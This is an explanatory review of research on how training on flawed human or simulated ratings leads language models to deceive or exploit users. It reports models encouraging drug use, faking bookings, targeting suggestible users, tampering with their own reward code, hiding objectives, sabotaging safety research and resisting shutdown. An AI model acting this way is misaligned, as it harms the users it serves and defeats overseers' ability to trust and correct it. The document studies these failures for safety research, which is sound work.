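The original model almost always behaved well in most of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The trained assistant told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a couple it had reserved their anniversary dinner when the reservation system was down. It suggested to a transplant patient that missing a dose of the medicine that protects the new organ wouldn't make much difference.

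In all four settings, training rewarded the worse answer. In the booking task it also penalised the honest answer, because users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned an error. A policy that cared about users would have kept scoring near the bottom of the scale, however politely it explained the failure.

Only the booking task hides a fact from the user. In therapy-style talk, the user can read the harmful advice in full but welcomes it, though an outsider would recognise the harm at once. In the advice setting, the harm comes after the rating. The researchers instructed the simulated user to enjoy the harmful step, which raised the ratings of the assistant's later replies. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the step.

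### When only two per cent of users are exploitable

Most people who ask for help with an addiction presumably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy-style conversations in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the assistant saw notes that described the user as easily led if they were in the 2 per cent, and as independent if they weren't.

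| Assistant | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained only with exploitable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2 per cent exploitable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The assistant trained on the mixed population learned to treat the two groups differently. The researchers twice showed it the same message from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the assistant praised him for facing the problem and suggested looking for its causes. When they described him as suggestible, it told him to shout more often and with more passion.

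The ratings show why the assistant needed to tell users apart. If it had encouraged everyone in the mixed population as the second assistant did, its average rating would have been about 1.6, compared with 6.7 for the original model's advice. Without information about a user, harmful encouragement would score higher only if the chance that the user was exploitable exceeded about 55 per cent. A cue in the notes can raise that chance to nearly 100 per cent for a few people, so the assistant can get higher ratings from this small minority by exploiting their regular mistake, even though the mistake hardly affects the average.

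The words "easily led" might have suggested the strategy, so the researchers tested other cues. Half the users were exploitable, and in one version these users liked red while the others liked blue. The assistant learned this distinction faster than the one based on character. A rule such as "encourage people who like red" was enough to earn the reward, so the assistant needed no information about why someone was vulnerable.

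In the two hardest versions, exploitable users' first messages differed from other users' only subtly or not at all, but the assistant could learn more from the second message. It gave harmful replies in about 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent with the others. An assistant that learns to target a minority of users can therefore also harm people who would never have rated the behaviour highly.

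This kind of targeting is harder with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about who will score its answer. It can still exploit errors that many annotators share. Annotators who talk with the model before rating it also reveal something about themselves, which makes their situation closer to that of users.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into each round, using comparisons from HH-RLHF and a similar public dataset. Even when these comparisons made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they did improve the assistant's results on standard safety tests. In one test, the assistant completed each of 400 sentences 25 times, and the researchers measured the share of sentences that received at least one toxic ending. This share was 12 per cent before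 training, 18 per cent after training with exploitable users, and 4 per cent when the researchers added safety data. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the assistant trained with safety data was the safest, though it still encouraged users to harm themselves.

The tests also failed to detect the assistant trained with 2 per cent exploitable users. It scored about the same as the original model on toxicity and two tests of sycophancy, because the test prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful replies. Developers can look for such behaviour in conversations like those used in training, but outside testers usually don't have access to such conversations.

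The second safeguard was a filter in which another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

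In therapy-style talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. After such training, it told a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job. Borderline replies that lean towards encouragement presumably still get better ratings than those that don't, so training keeps making the assistant more encouraging.

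In the other two settings, the filter missed subtler forms of influence. It stopped the assistant from inventing successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and was a little worried about subtitles. When the ticket system failed, the assistant didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this didn't help much. Talking users out of booking is harder to catch than a false booking, which the user would eventually have discovered.

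### Ratings given before and after the outcome

In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a customer who needs one feature chooses among three products, such as televisions. Only the assistant can see the full specifications, so the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a product with the feature is worth the lowest price among the products that have it divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest of them is worth 1.

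A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked the more satisfactory of two shops' assistants. For ordinary feedback, it picked right after the conversation. For hindsight feedback, it first received a simulated outcome showing whether the product it had bought met its needs. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on one kind of feedback or the other.

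The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on a scale from −1 to 1. The first method fits a reward model and uses it to score new answers as the assistant produces them, while the second learns directly from the fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Customer's satisfaction | Real value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
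| Directly on comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A value of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Immediate feedback did more damage when the assistant could keep producing new answers for the reward model to score. This fits Shapira and colleagues' prediction that stronger optimisation amplifies a reward gap, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

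In one conversation, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. The specifications listed this feature for two televisions and didn't mention it for the third, which was the cheapest. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that all three had it, and the customer bought the cheapest. The assistant trained with hindsight said that the specifications didn't show whether the cheapest had it, and recommended the less expensive of the other two.

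During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while real value fell, so the simulated customers were rewarding false claims. Feedback given in hindsight changed which answer received the higher reward. These customers mispredict what will happen when they act on the assistant's advice, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In the model by Lang and colleagues, raters instead misjudge what an agent has already done.

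### What hindsight corrects

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches the truth as raters see further ahead. Suppose a person's experience at each step is worth between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. If raters see $N$ steps of the outcome, their estimate of the difference between two assistants' real value is wrong by at most

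$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is 9 points when raters see no later steps, about 1.1 when they see 20 and less than 0.05 when they see 50. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives the distant future more weight, so raters have to see many more steps to keep the error small. The result also assumes that raters correctly judge what they see.

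In practice a model has to predict the outcome. The researchers argue that its mistakes are tolerable because they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. Even when they used the small model they were training to simulate the outcomes, the assistant reached a real value of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator. But making the mistakes independent of the conversation removes only one way to exploit the feedback. A simulator that regularly underestimated how often people regain weight would still reward an assistant for recommending crash diets, because the mistake depends on the recommended action and a model could learn to predict it.

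The shopping task is also a mild test of delayed consequences, because a rater with the television's specifications could have caught the false claim about its feature immediately. A simulator that rewards good advice about dieting or a family quarrel would have to predict how a person's life will go, which is much harder than looking up a product.

Feedback given with hindsight can also miss smaller errors. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three machines had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with hindsight presented the $950 machine as the only suitable one. The customer would find that the racks adjusted and be satisfied, without learning about the cheaper machine. On the researchers' measure, this purchase scores 0.81, far better than an unsuitable one, but an honest recommendation would have scored 1. The feedback no longer rewarded false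 claims about the product, but it didn't penalize the assistant for withholding an alternative. Raters who saw the full facts about all three products could have given the assistant a lower rating for the omission.

### How far simulated raters limit the results

Liang and colleagues also tested their assistants on 200 people in the United States, half with each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked an assistant about products, made an imaginary purchase, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. They rated it again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

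| Feedback used in training | First rating | Later rating | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The false claims clearly misled real people. But the first ratings differ by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. The simulated customers had favored the misleading assistant, while these participants just didn't mark it down. If people like them had supplied the training feedback, the pressure towards false claims might have been much weaker. This remains uncertain because each participant met only one assistant, and people who compare two may notice smaller differences in how helpful each one sounds.

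The researchers also compared the simulated customer directly with people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each chose between two shops, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are consistent with a true agreement rate of about 70 per cent. The majority choice also does not show how many people disagreed.

Williams and colleagues used no human participants, partly because it would be unethical to expose people to such advice. Their results show what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but don't measure how many users do. They also concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool always to fail and for harmful actions always to feel good. They respond that the experiment with 2 per cent of users needs only a small minority to give such ratings. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues makes a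 mild version of this behaviour plausible, since people rated advice more highly when it endorsed their conduct, but approving of support in a quarrel is less extreme than approving of encouragement to take heroin.

Wen and colleagues offer the best evidence about real raters, because people's judgements shaped the rewards for question answering and people evaluated the results of both tasks. But the models weren't trained on the evaluators' verdicts, and finer-grained questions might have helped the evaluators catch more errors.

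All the trained models were small by the standards of 2026. Williams and colleagues repeated their training with Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased at every size. The effect is therefore probably not specific to Llama-3-8B, but these results don't show how a leading assistant would respond to the same feedback. A more capable model might recognise exploitable users from subtler cues. It could also solve more of the programming problems correctly, and so earn the full reward without misleading anyone.

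### Behaviour outside the training tasks

An assistant's behavior in new situations gives some evidence of what it has learned. Williams and colleagues trained one assistant to give advice about actions, and it also began to report failed bookings as successful, though it had never trained on bookings. Its average rating on that task was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The assistant trained on therapy-style talk also pleased users who had political questions. But training on bookings or politics hardly raised ratings in the other settings.

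When the therapy-style assistant trained only with exploitable users talked to users who wanted sound advice, its rating fell from 6.8 to 1.4. The notes described these users as independent, so a policy that worked out what each user would approve of should have done much better. The assistant seems to have learned a habit of encouraging people and kept doing so even when users disapproved. However, it had never received a low rating for encouragement, so it may instead have predicted approval and been wrong.

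Liang and colleagues found that shopping training also affected performance on general tests. On a set of tests for invented information, the share of correct answers went from 44 per cent to 43 after training on immediate feedback and to 50 after training with hindsight. On a separate question-answering test, accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent after training on immediate feedback and was 58 per cent after training with hindsight. Learning to make false claims about televisions may therefore weaken accuracy elsewhere, but the effect varied between tests.

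Williams and colleagues also let their trained models write out private reasoning before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with a strategy for manipulating the user, but more often it presented the rewarded action as good for the user, which the researchers compare to motivated reasoning in people. Such a model could encourage someone to keep smoking while describing the advice as kind in its reasoning. The training that changed the model's behaviour could therefore also mislead a developer who read its reasoning to find out whether it cared about users.

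## Experiments on whether rewarded mistakes teach a wider motive

Williams and colleagues trained assistants that pleased simulated users at the users' expense, but neither the assistants' replies nor their written reasoning established what they had learned to pursue. The same doubt arises with much simpler systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded in a game for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, not to look for the coin. Both rules produce the same moves and score in training, so telling them apart requires a level with the coin somewhere else.

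### Three things a rewarded mistake could teach

Suppose raters wrongly believe that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and training rewards an assistant for agreeing. The assistant could learn to want approval in general and say whatever it expects the rater to score highly. It could learn a narrow habit of endorsing this claim and others that sound like it. Or it could form a sincere but wrong idea of what is good. For instance, it could still try to tell people the truth but treat the raters' approval as evidence that the claim is true.

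| New situation | General wish for approval | Narrow habit | Sincere but wrong idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater is a physiologist who knows the claim is false | Corrects the claim | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| The assistant reads good evidence against the claim, but the raters still believe it | Repeats it | Repeats it | Corrects it |
| The assistant learns of a different mistake that raters make | Exploits it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
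| The assistant can change its own score | May do so | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

Real behaviour can be a mixture of the three. An assistant that wants approval may also behave well whenever it suspects a test. A broad habit, such as agreeing with any opinion the user states, looks like a wish for approval in most conversations. Researchers can't tell the three apart from scores alone, because a model that has memorised a list of exceptions can score as high as one with a general strategy when rater errors are few. They therefore have to look at what a model does in situations it never trained on.

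### A model built to exploit its raters' biases

Researchers deliberately built the clearest case of a model exploiting errors that had never earned it a reward. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and answers that end with film recommendations. The researchers then trained the model to act on all but five of these biases and to conceal this. The finished model also acted on the five they had left out.

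Separate habits wouldn't explain the model's behaviour on the five held-back biases. Chocolate in a recipe has nothing in common with needless decimal places except that, according to the documents, reward models favour both. The result therefore fits a general wish for approval, which would lead a model to exploit a new rater mistake once it learned of it. However, the researchers had told the model about the biases, rewarded it for exploiting them and trained it in concealment. They showed that a model can follow such a policy and apply it to new cases, but they did not show that ordinary feedback produces one.

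The documents might also have changed the model's behaviour directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments on reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended. Training on documents that discussed an AI model's tendency to reward hack, but gave no examples of it, could increase or decrease the behaviour. A model that has read that AI systems put chocolate in recipes may simply imitate those systems.

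A replication gives some evidence that the later training mattered too. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. They then scored answers by how many of the relevant biases each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt over the two lowest. This raised exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-back biases above the level produced by the documents alone. When they instead trained the model to imitate only high-scoring answers, it did not extend the behaviour to the held-back biases. What a model learns from a rewarded mistake may therefore depend on the training method as well as the mistake.

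The team also found a hint of a shared mechanism inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama model, this feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text. The feature links the behaviours to one another and to the documents, but it doesn't measure the model's motive.

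Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams worked out the hidden objective, using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The training data included documents explaining the objective, which gave the successful teams an advantage that auditors of an ordinary assistant might lack.

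Training can reward what a model says about its own motives, and questioning the replica became useless once its makers had trained it to resist. Before that training, it told a curious user that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. Afterwards, it described the same habits as helpful touches and almost never admitted the biases, even when the automated questioner already had that information. Two indirect methods had worked occasionally on the original model. Having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of an assistant revealed them in 11.4 per cent. Neither method worked on the replica.

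### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises an earlier Anthropic experiment, by Denison and colleagues, that tested whether learning to please a rater could lead a model to take control of its own score. The researchers put a model through a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. It began by echoing users' political views and later altered a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, which it had never trained on, the model had access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward.

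The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials. The difference is far too large to be chance, and flattering a conservative has no obvious connection to editing a reward function except that both raise the score. But a model with a strong wish for reward would presumably have done this more than once in 700 trials.

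Adding harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training away the flattery reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the early and late forms of cheating partly depended on something the model had learned that was common to both. The researchers had designed each step of the series to reward dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private space to plan, so Anthropic made no claim about how often the assistants of 2024 would tamper.

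### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

Later experiments found that learned cheating can spread to new behavior in a way that none of the three possibilities predicts. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with words the grader would count. The models went on to cheat on new tasks. When they could choose their grader, they tended to pick less knowledgeable ones, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high scores. A wish for approval would explain all of these behaviors.

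A desire to please graders wouldn't explain GPT-4.1's other behavior. The model also talked about setting up a dictatorship, suggested that a user poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down, none of which would have pleased a grader. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to unrelated misconduct. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the model detects ill intent in its training examples and moves away from its usual helpful character as a whole. On this account, a model trained to cheat learns to act like an assistant that cheats, and such an assistant would probably behave badly in other ways too.

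Tan and colleagues also produced some of this misconduct without examples of cheating, by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The spread of misconduct therefore doesn't by itself show that a model understood its rewarded behaviour as a way of fooling a rater.

In these studies the models copied cheating that someone else had written. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) came closer to ordinary training. The researchers told a model about some exploits, through documents or in its instructions, and then applied reinforcement learning to coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded. It then cooperated with malicious users, pretended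 to share its developers' aims and, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not in tasks where it acted on a computer.

Others have tried to reproduce this, with mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found it easy to produce cheating but not wider misconduct. In one of their tests, the model works at a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can frame a colleague by inventing a violation. The table gives results for models that learned of the exploits from documents and then learned to cheat in training.

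| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Average misconduct over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 5.7% |

Most of the increase came from this one test. For Olmo 7B, the increase is also hard to attribute to the cheating, because misconduct also rose in a comparison model trained on the same tasks without the exploits. Two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents alone. When the larger one also received hints, it did learn to cheat, but its misconduct fell.

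A further replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), found clearer effects. It gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to get round them. In runs where the model learned to cheat, its behaviour became broadly worse at about the same time, while runs where it never learned to cheat showed no such change. This makes it more likely that the cheating caused the change, though the result comes from one model and one set of tasks.

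Training on some ways of cheating also spreads unevenly to new ones. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. Only after this training could two models find one new kind, which replaces a working part of a program with a mock-up, but the researchers describe this as an exception. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, conclude from a survey of the field that harmless-looking shortcuts can grow into a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. Some models have plainly made that step, but results vary between models, runs and tests, so it looks like a possible result of rewarded cheating rather than the usual one.

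### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

A small change to the training instructions can prevent much of the spread from cheating to other misconduct. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, or say that it is acceptable, and leave that sentence out afterwards. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its other conduct stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already introduced this use of the method in their own experiment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that it cut the wider misconduct there by 75 to 90 per cent.

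The model cheats and earns reward for it with or without the added sentence permitting it, so reward can't be all that determines what the model learns. Getting round a test follows the instructions when the model has permission, but otherwise it breaks them, and training then strengthens whatever in the model leads it to break instructions.

This also suggests that the wider misconduct isn't approval-seeking. An instruction to care only about passing the tests should, if anything, encourage a model to pursue its score, yet the misconduct largely disappears. But the misconduct evaluations don't measure whether an inoculated model has come to want approval, and it could be free of malice and still give raters whatever they will score highly.

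Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the behaviour is. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training needs to change the model's general behaviour less to produce it.

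In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sycophancy. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and the assistant praised the user before working through it. The user was always right, so no training example rewarded a mistake. The model still learned to agree with users who were wrong, which supports the warning by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that data full of valid claims can teach agreement in general. Most wordings of an instruction that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, while instructions to praise the user mostly didn't.

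The method is sensitive to wording. In the same experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in Olmo 7B, and the highest rates of misconduct on two tests occurred with sentences meant to prevent it. They trained only one model with each wording, under settings that they later found tend to produce less misconduct.

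Some of the successes may also have a less interesting explanation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke point out that a model can learn to behave in a certain way only when a particular sentence is present. Researchers then test the model without that sentence, so the behaviour seems to have gone. Even an arbitrary sentence unrelated to the behaviour can have this effect. This is unlikely to explain all the successes, because Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues both found that irrelevant sentences worked much less well than relevant ones. But the unwanted behaviour can return. Some of Tan and colleagues' inoculated models misbehaved broadly when told that they wrote insecure code, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that the unwanted behaviour can appear under unrelated instructions too.

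Permission may not be essential either. *Inoculation Adapters* reports improved results from a method that brings out the unwanted trait during training by adding to the model's weights, with no sentence permitting the trait. The important factor may be that something temporary already supplies the behaviour, whether or not the model understands it as allowed.

### Approving of cheating without being protected by it

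If the model's understanding of the act were what mattered, convincing the model beforehand that the act is fine should help. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

The documents did not protect the model. After it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct in every run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without reading the documents. The documents had already increased misconduct on one test before any cheating began, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

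Other documents did shape what the model learned. The team wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents and then taught to cheat judged actions by their consequences more often when answering moral questions, whereas learning to cheat without the documents had no meaningful effect on its answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could attach a new trait to cheating but could not break the existing link between cheating and misconduct, which the model presumably learned from the vast amount of text used in its initial training. They allow that much more training on such documents might break that link.

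This complicates the idea of a sincere but wrong belief. The model sincerely thought, by every test of its opinions, that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but rewarding it for reward hacking still made it behave badly. Similarly, if a developer asked an assistant whether flattery was kind and it gave a thoughtful defence of flattery, the developer would learn little about how further reward for flattery would change the assistant.

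### When a student outdoes a faulty supervisor

Other experiments show models learning past their supervisors' errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on a task with correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels, and calculated how much of the gap it had closed:

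$$\frac{\text{accuracy of student}-\text{accuracy of supervisor}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{accuracy of supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and the large model 90 per cent when trained on correct labels, the student has closed half the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would close none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 closed about half the gap when it learned from the labels of a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It closed nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term that rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. GPT-4 had already learned something about the tasks in its earlier training, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. This is the hopeful possibility for users, because a model that treats ratings as a rough indication of what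 is true or useful could do better than its raters.

The result was much weaker on the task that matters most for RLHF, learning which of two assistant answers people would prefer. There the student closed only about a tenth of the gap. Students also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes when trained for too long, so in some settings their real accuracy rose and then fell while their agreement with the labels kept improving.

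Whether a student copies an error depends largely on how easily it can predict the error. It does best to ignore random mistakes in the labels, but it will learn a misconception the labelers share if it fits the labels closely enough. Burns and colleagues warned that their small supervisors might make errors that are unusually hard for a student to copy. Future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to copy, which is close to Yudkowsky's point in *AGI Ruin*.

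A student also can't correct a mistake that it shares with its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that the student gained more when it and its supervisor knew different things. They also found that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, which is a problem for developers who use one model to train another.

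Some later work avoids relying on a faulty supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a team including researchers at Anthropic had models label examples themselves, choosing the labels that best fitted together. On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. For judging helpfulness, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The method works only for ideas the model already has, so it couldn't teach a model an arbitrary preference of its developers. It also wouldn't correct a misconception that fits with the model's other mistakes.

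The student models in the weak-to-strong experiments learned from fixed sets of labels. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a model for finding outputs that exploit a rater's weak points, which may be why the models trained by Wen and colleagues became more convincing but hardly more correct. The weak-to-strong experiments show that a model doesn't have to copy its supervisor's errors, but they don't show what happens when it gets more reward for each error it exploits.

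### Why none of these experiments observes care

The experiments differ in how much the researchers supplied. Marks and colleagues trained the strategy itself into their model. Denison and colleagues rewarded a series of cheats and then tested whether the model would go a step further, while Taylor and colleagues gave their models examples to copy. MacDiarmid and colleagues and the teams that followed them gave their models knowledge of the exploits, but any wider misconduct arose without being rewarded.

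OpenAI reports that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. A model needs this kind of reasoning to seek approval across many situations. But the reasoning doesn't establish that approval is the model's aim, since a student who studies the marking scheme may also want to learn the subject.

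Sometimes such a model seems to persuade itself that it is doing the right thing. *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes models that interpreted a plainly bad action as what the developers had wanted, as if they had written their own inoculation prompt. The models may have been sincerely mistaken about what is good, or they may have completed the task out of habit and then made an excuse.

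Højmark and colleagues' method is meant to separate such cases by giving a model contrasting beliefs and measuring how its behaviour changes. For example, one copy of a model might learn that graders like long answers and another that they like short ones. Their answers should then differ in length only if the copies are trying to please graders. But beliefs planted through documents can be shallow, as Jose and Stastny found, so a model whose behaviour didn't change might still be seeking reward.

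Caring about users is harder to detect than seeking reward. These experiments counted exploits, acts of misconduct or correct answers. A model that does no harm in them might care about people, have a firm habit of following rules, or suspect that someone is watching. A more direct test would need a model that foresees a harm, knows that the rater will miss it, expects to lose reward by preventing it, and doesn't think it is in a test. If the model still protected the user, it would have acted as a model that cares about users would in that situation, though a strict rule against that particular harm would lead to the same choice.

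Asking a model about its motives is also difficult. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* discusses using honesty tests to find out whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Almost any question that touched on reward led the model to reason at length about what the testers would want it to think they wanted, and the resulting text could support nearly any interpretation.

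## Tests of ways to reduce rater error

Developers can change what training rewards without knowing a model's motive. If misleading answers score well because raters make predictable mistakes, reducing those mistakes should reduce the reward for misleading people. In her 2022 *Appendices*, Cotra makes much the same objection to several proposals of this kind. She argues that each would change which behaviour scores highest, but honesty still wouldn't always score best, and a capable model would learn to find the exceptions. Researchers have since tested versions of most of these proposals.

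### Better-informed raters

Developers could have better-informed people score the conversations that Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, has with less-informed people. If some users believe that the Earth is flat and the raters know better, Alex gets a higher score for telling those users the truth. Developers could add more levels, with sixth-graders scoring conversations with third-graders, ninth-graders scoring conversations with sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to always expect a better-informed judge. Cotra objects that Alex would know roughly who the best available raters are and could act as if they scored everything. Those raters can also be wrong. For example, the Church's brightest scholars in the 1400s would have marked Alex down for saying that the Earth orbits the Sun.

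In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the benefit of better information on one realistic task, judging whether a sentence from a Gemini answer is accurate. They collected 1,918 such sentences and used labels from high-quality raters as the standard. Ordinary crowdworkers, who could search the web, were right 75.1 per cent of the time, while an AI rater that also searched the web was right 87.7 per cent.

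The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and treated agreement between the runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI rater was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of crowdworkers. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI rater decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI rater had found.

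Wrong labels therefore fell from a quarter of the total to less than a tenth, but the AI rater made most of the remaining errors. The paper's figures imply that it mislabelled about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone, while people who saw its evidence mislabelled about 43 of the other 280. A policy trained on these labels would gain less from crowdworkers' oversights and more from learning where the AI rater is confident but wrong. Jain and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results don't show whether one would find those errors.

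### Help from AI critics

Developers can also give human raters an AI critic. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily make rating easier.

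Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI rater was least sure. When participants saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85 per cent of the time if the verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent without help. If the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI could be mistaken. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

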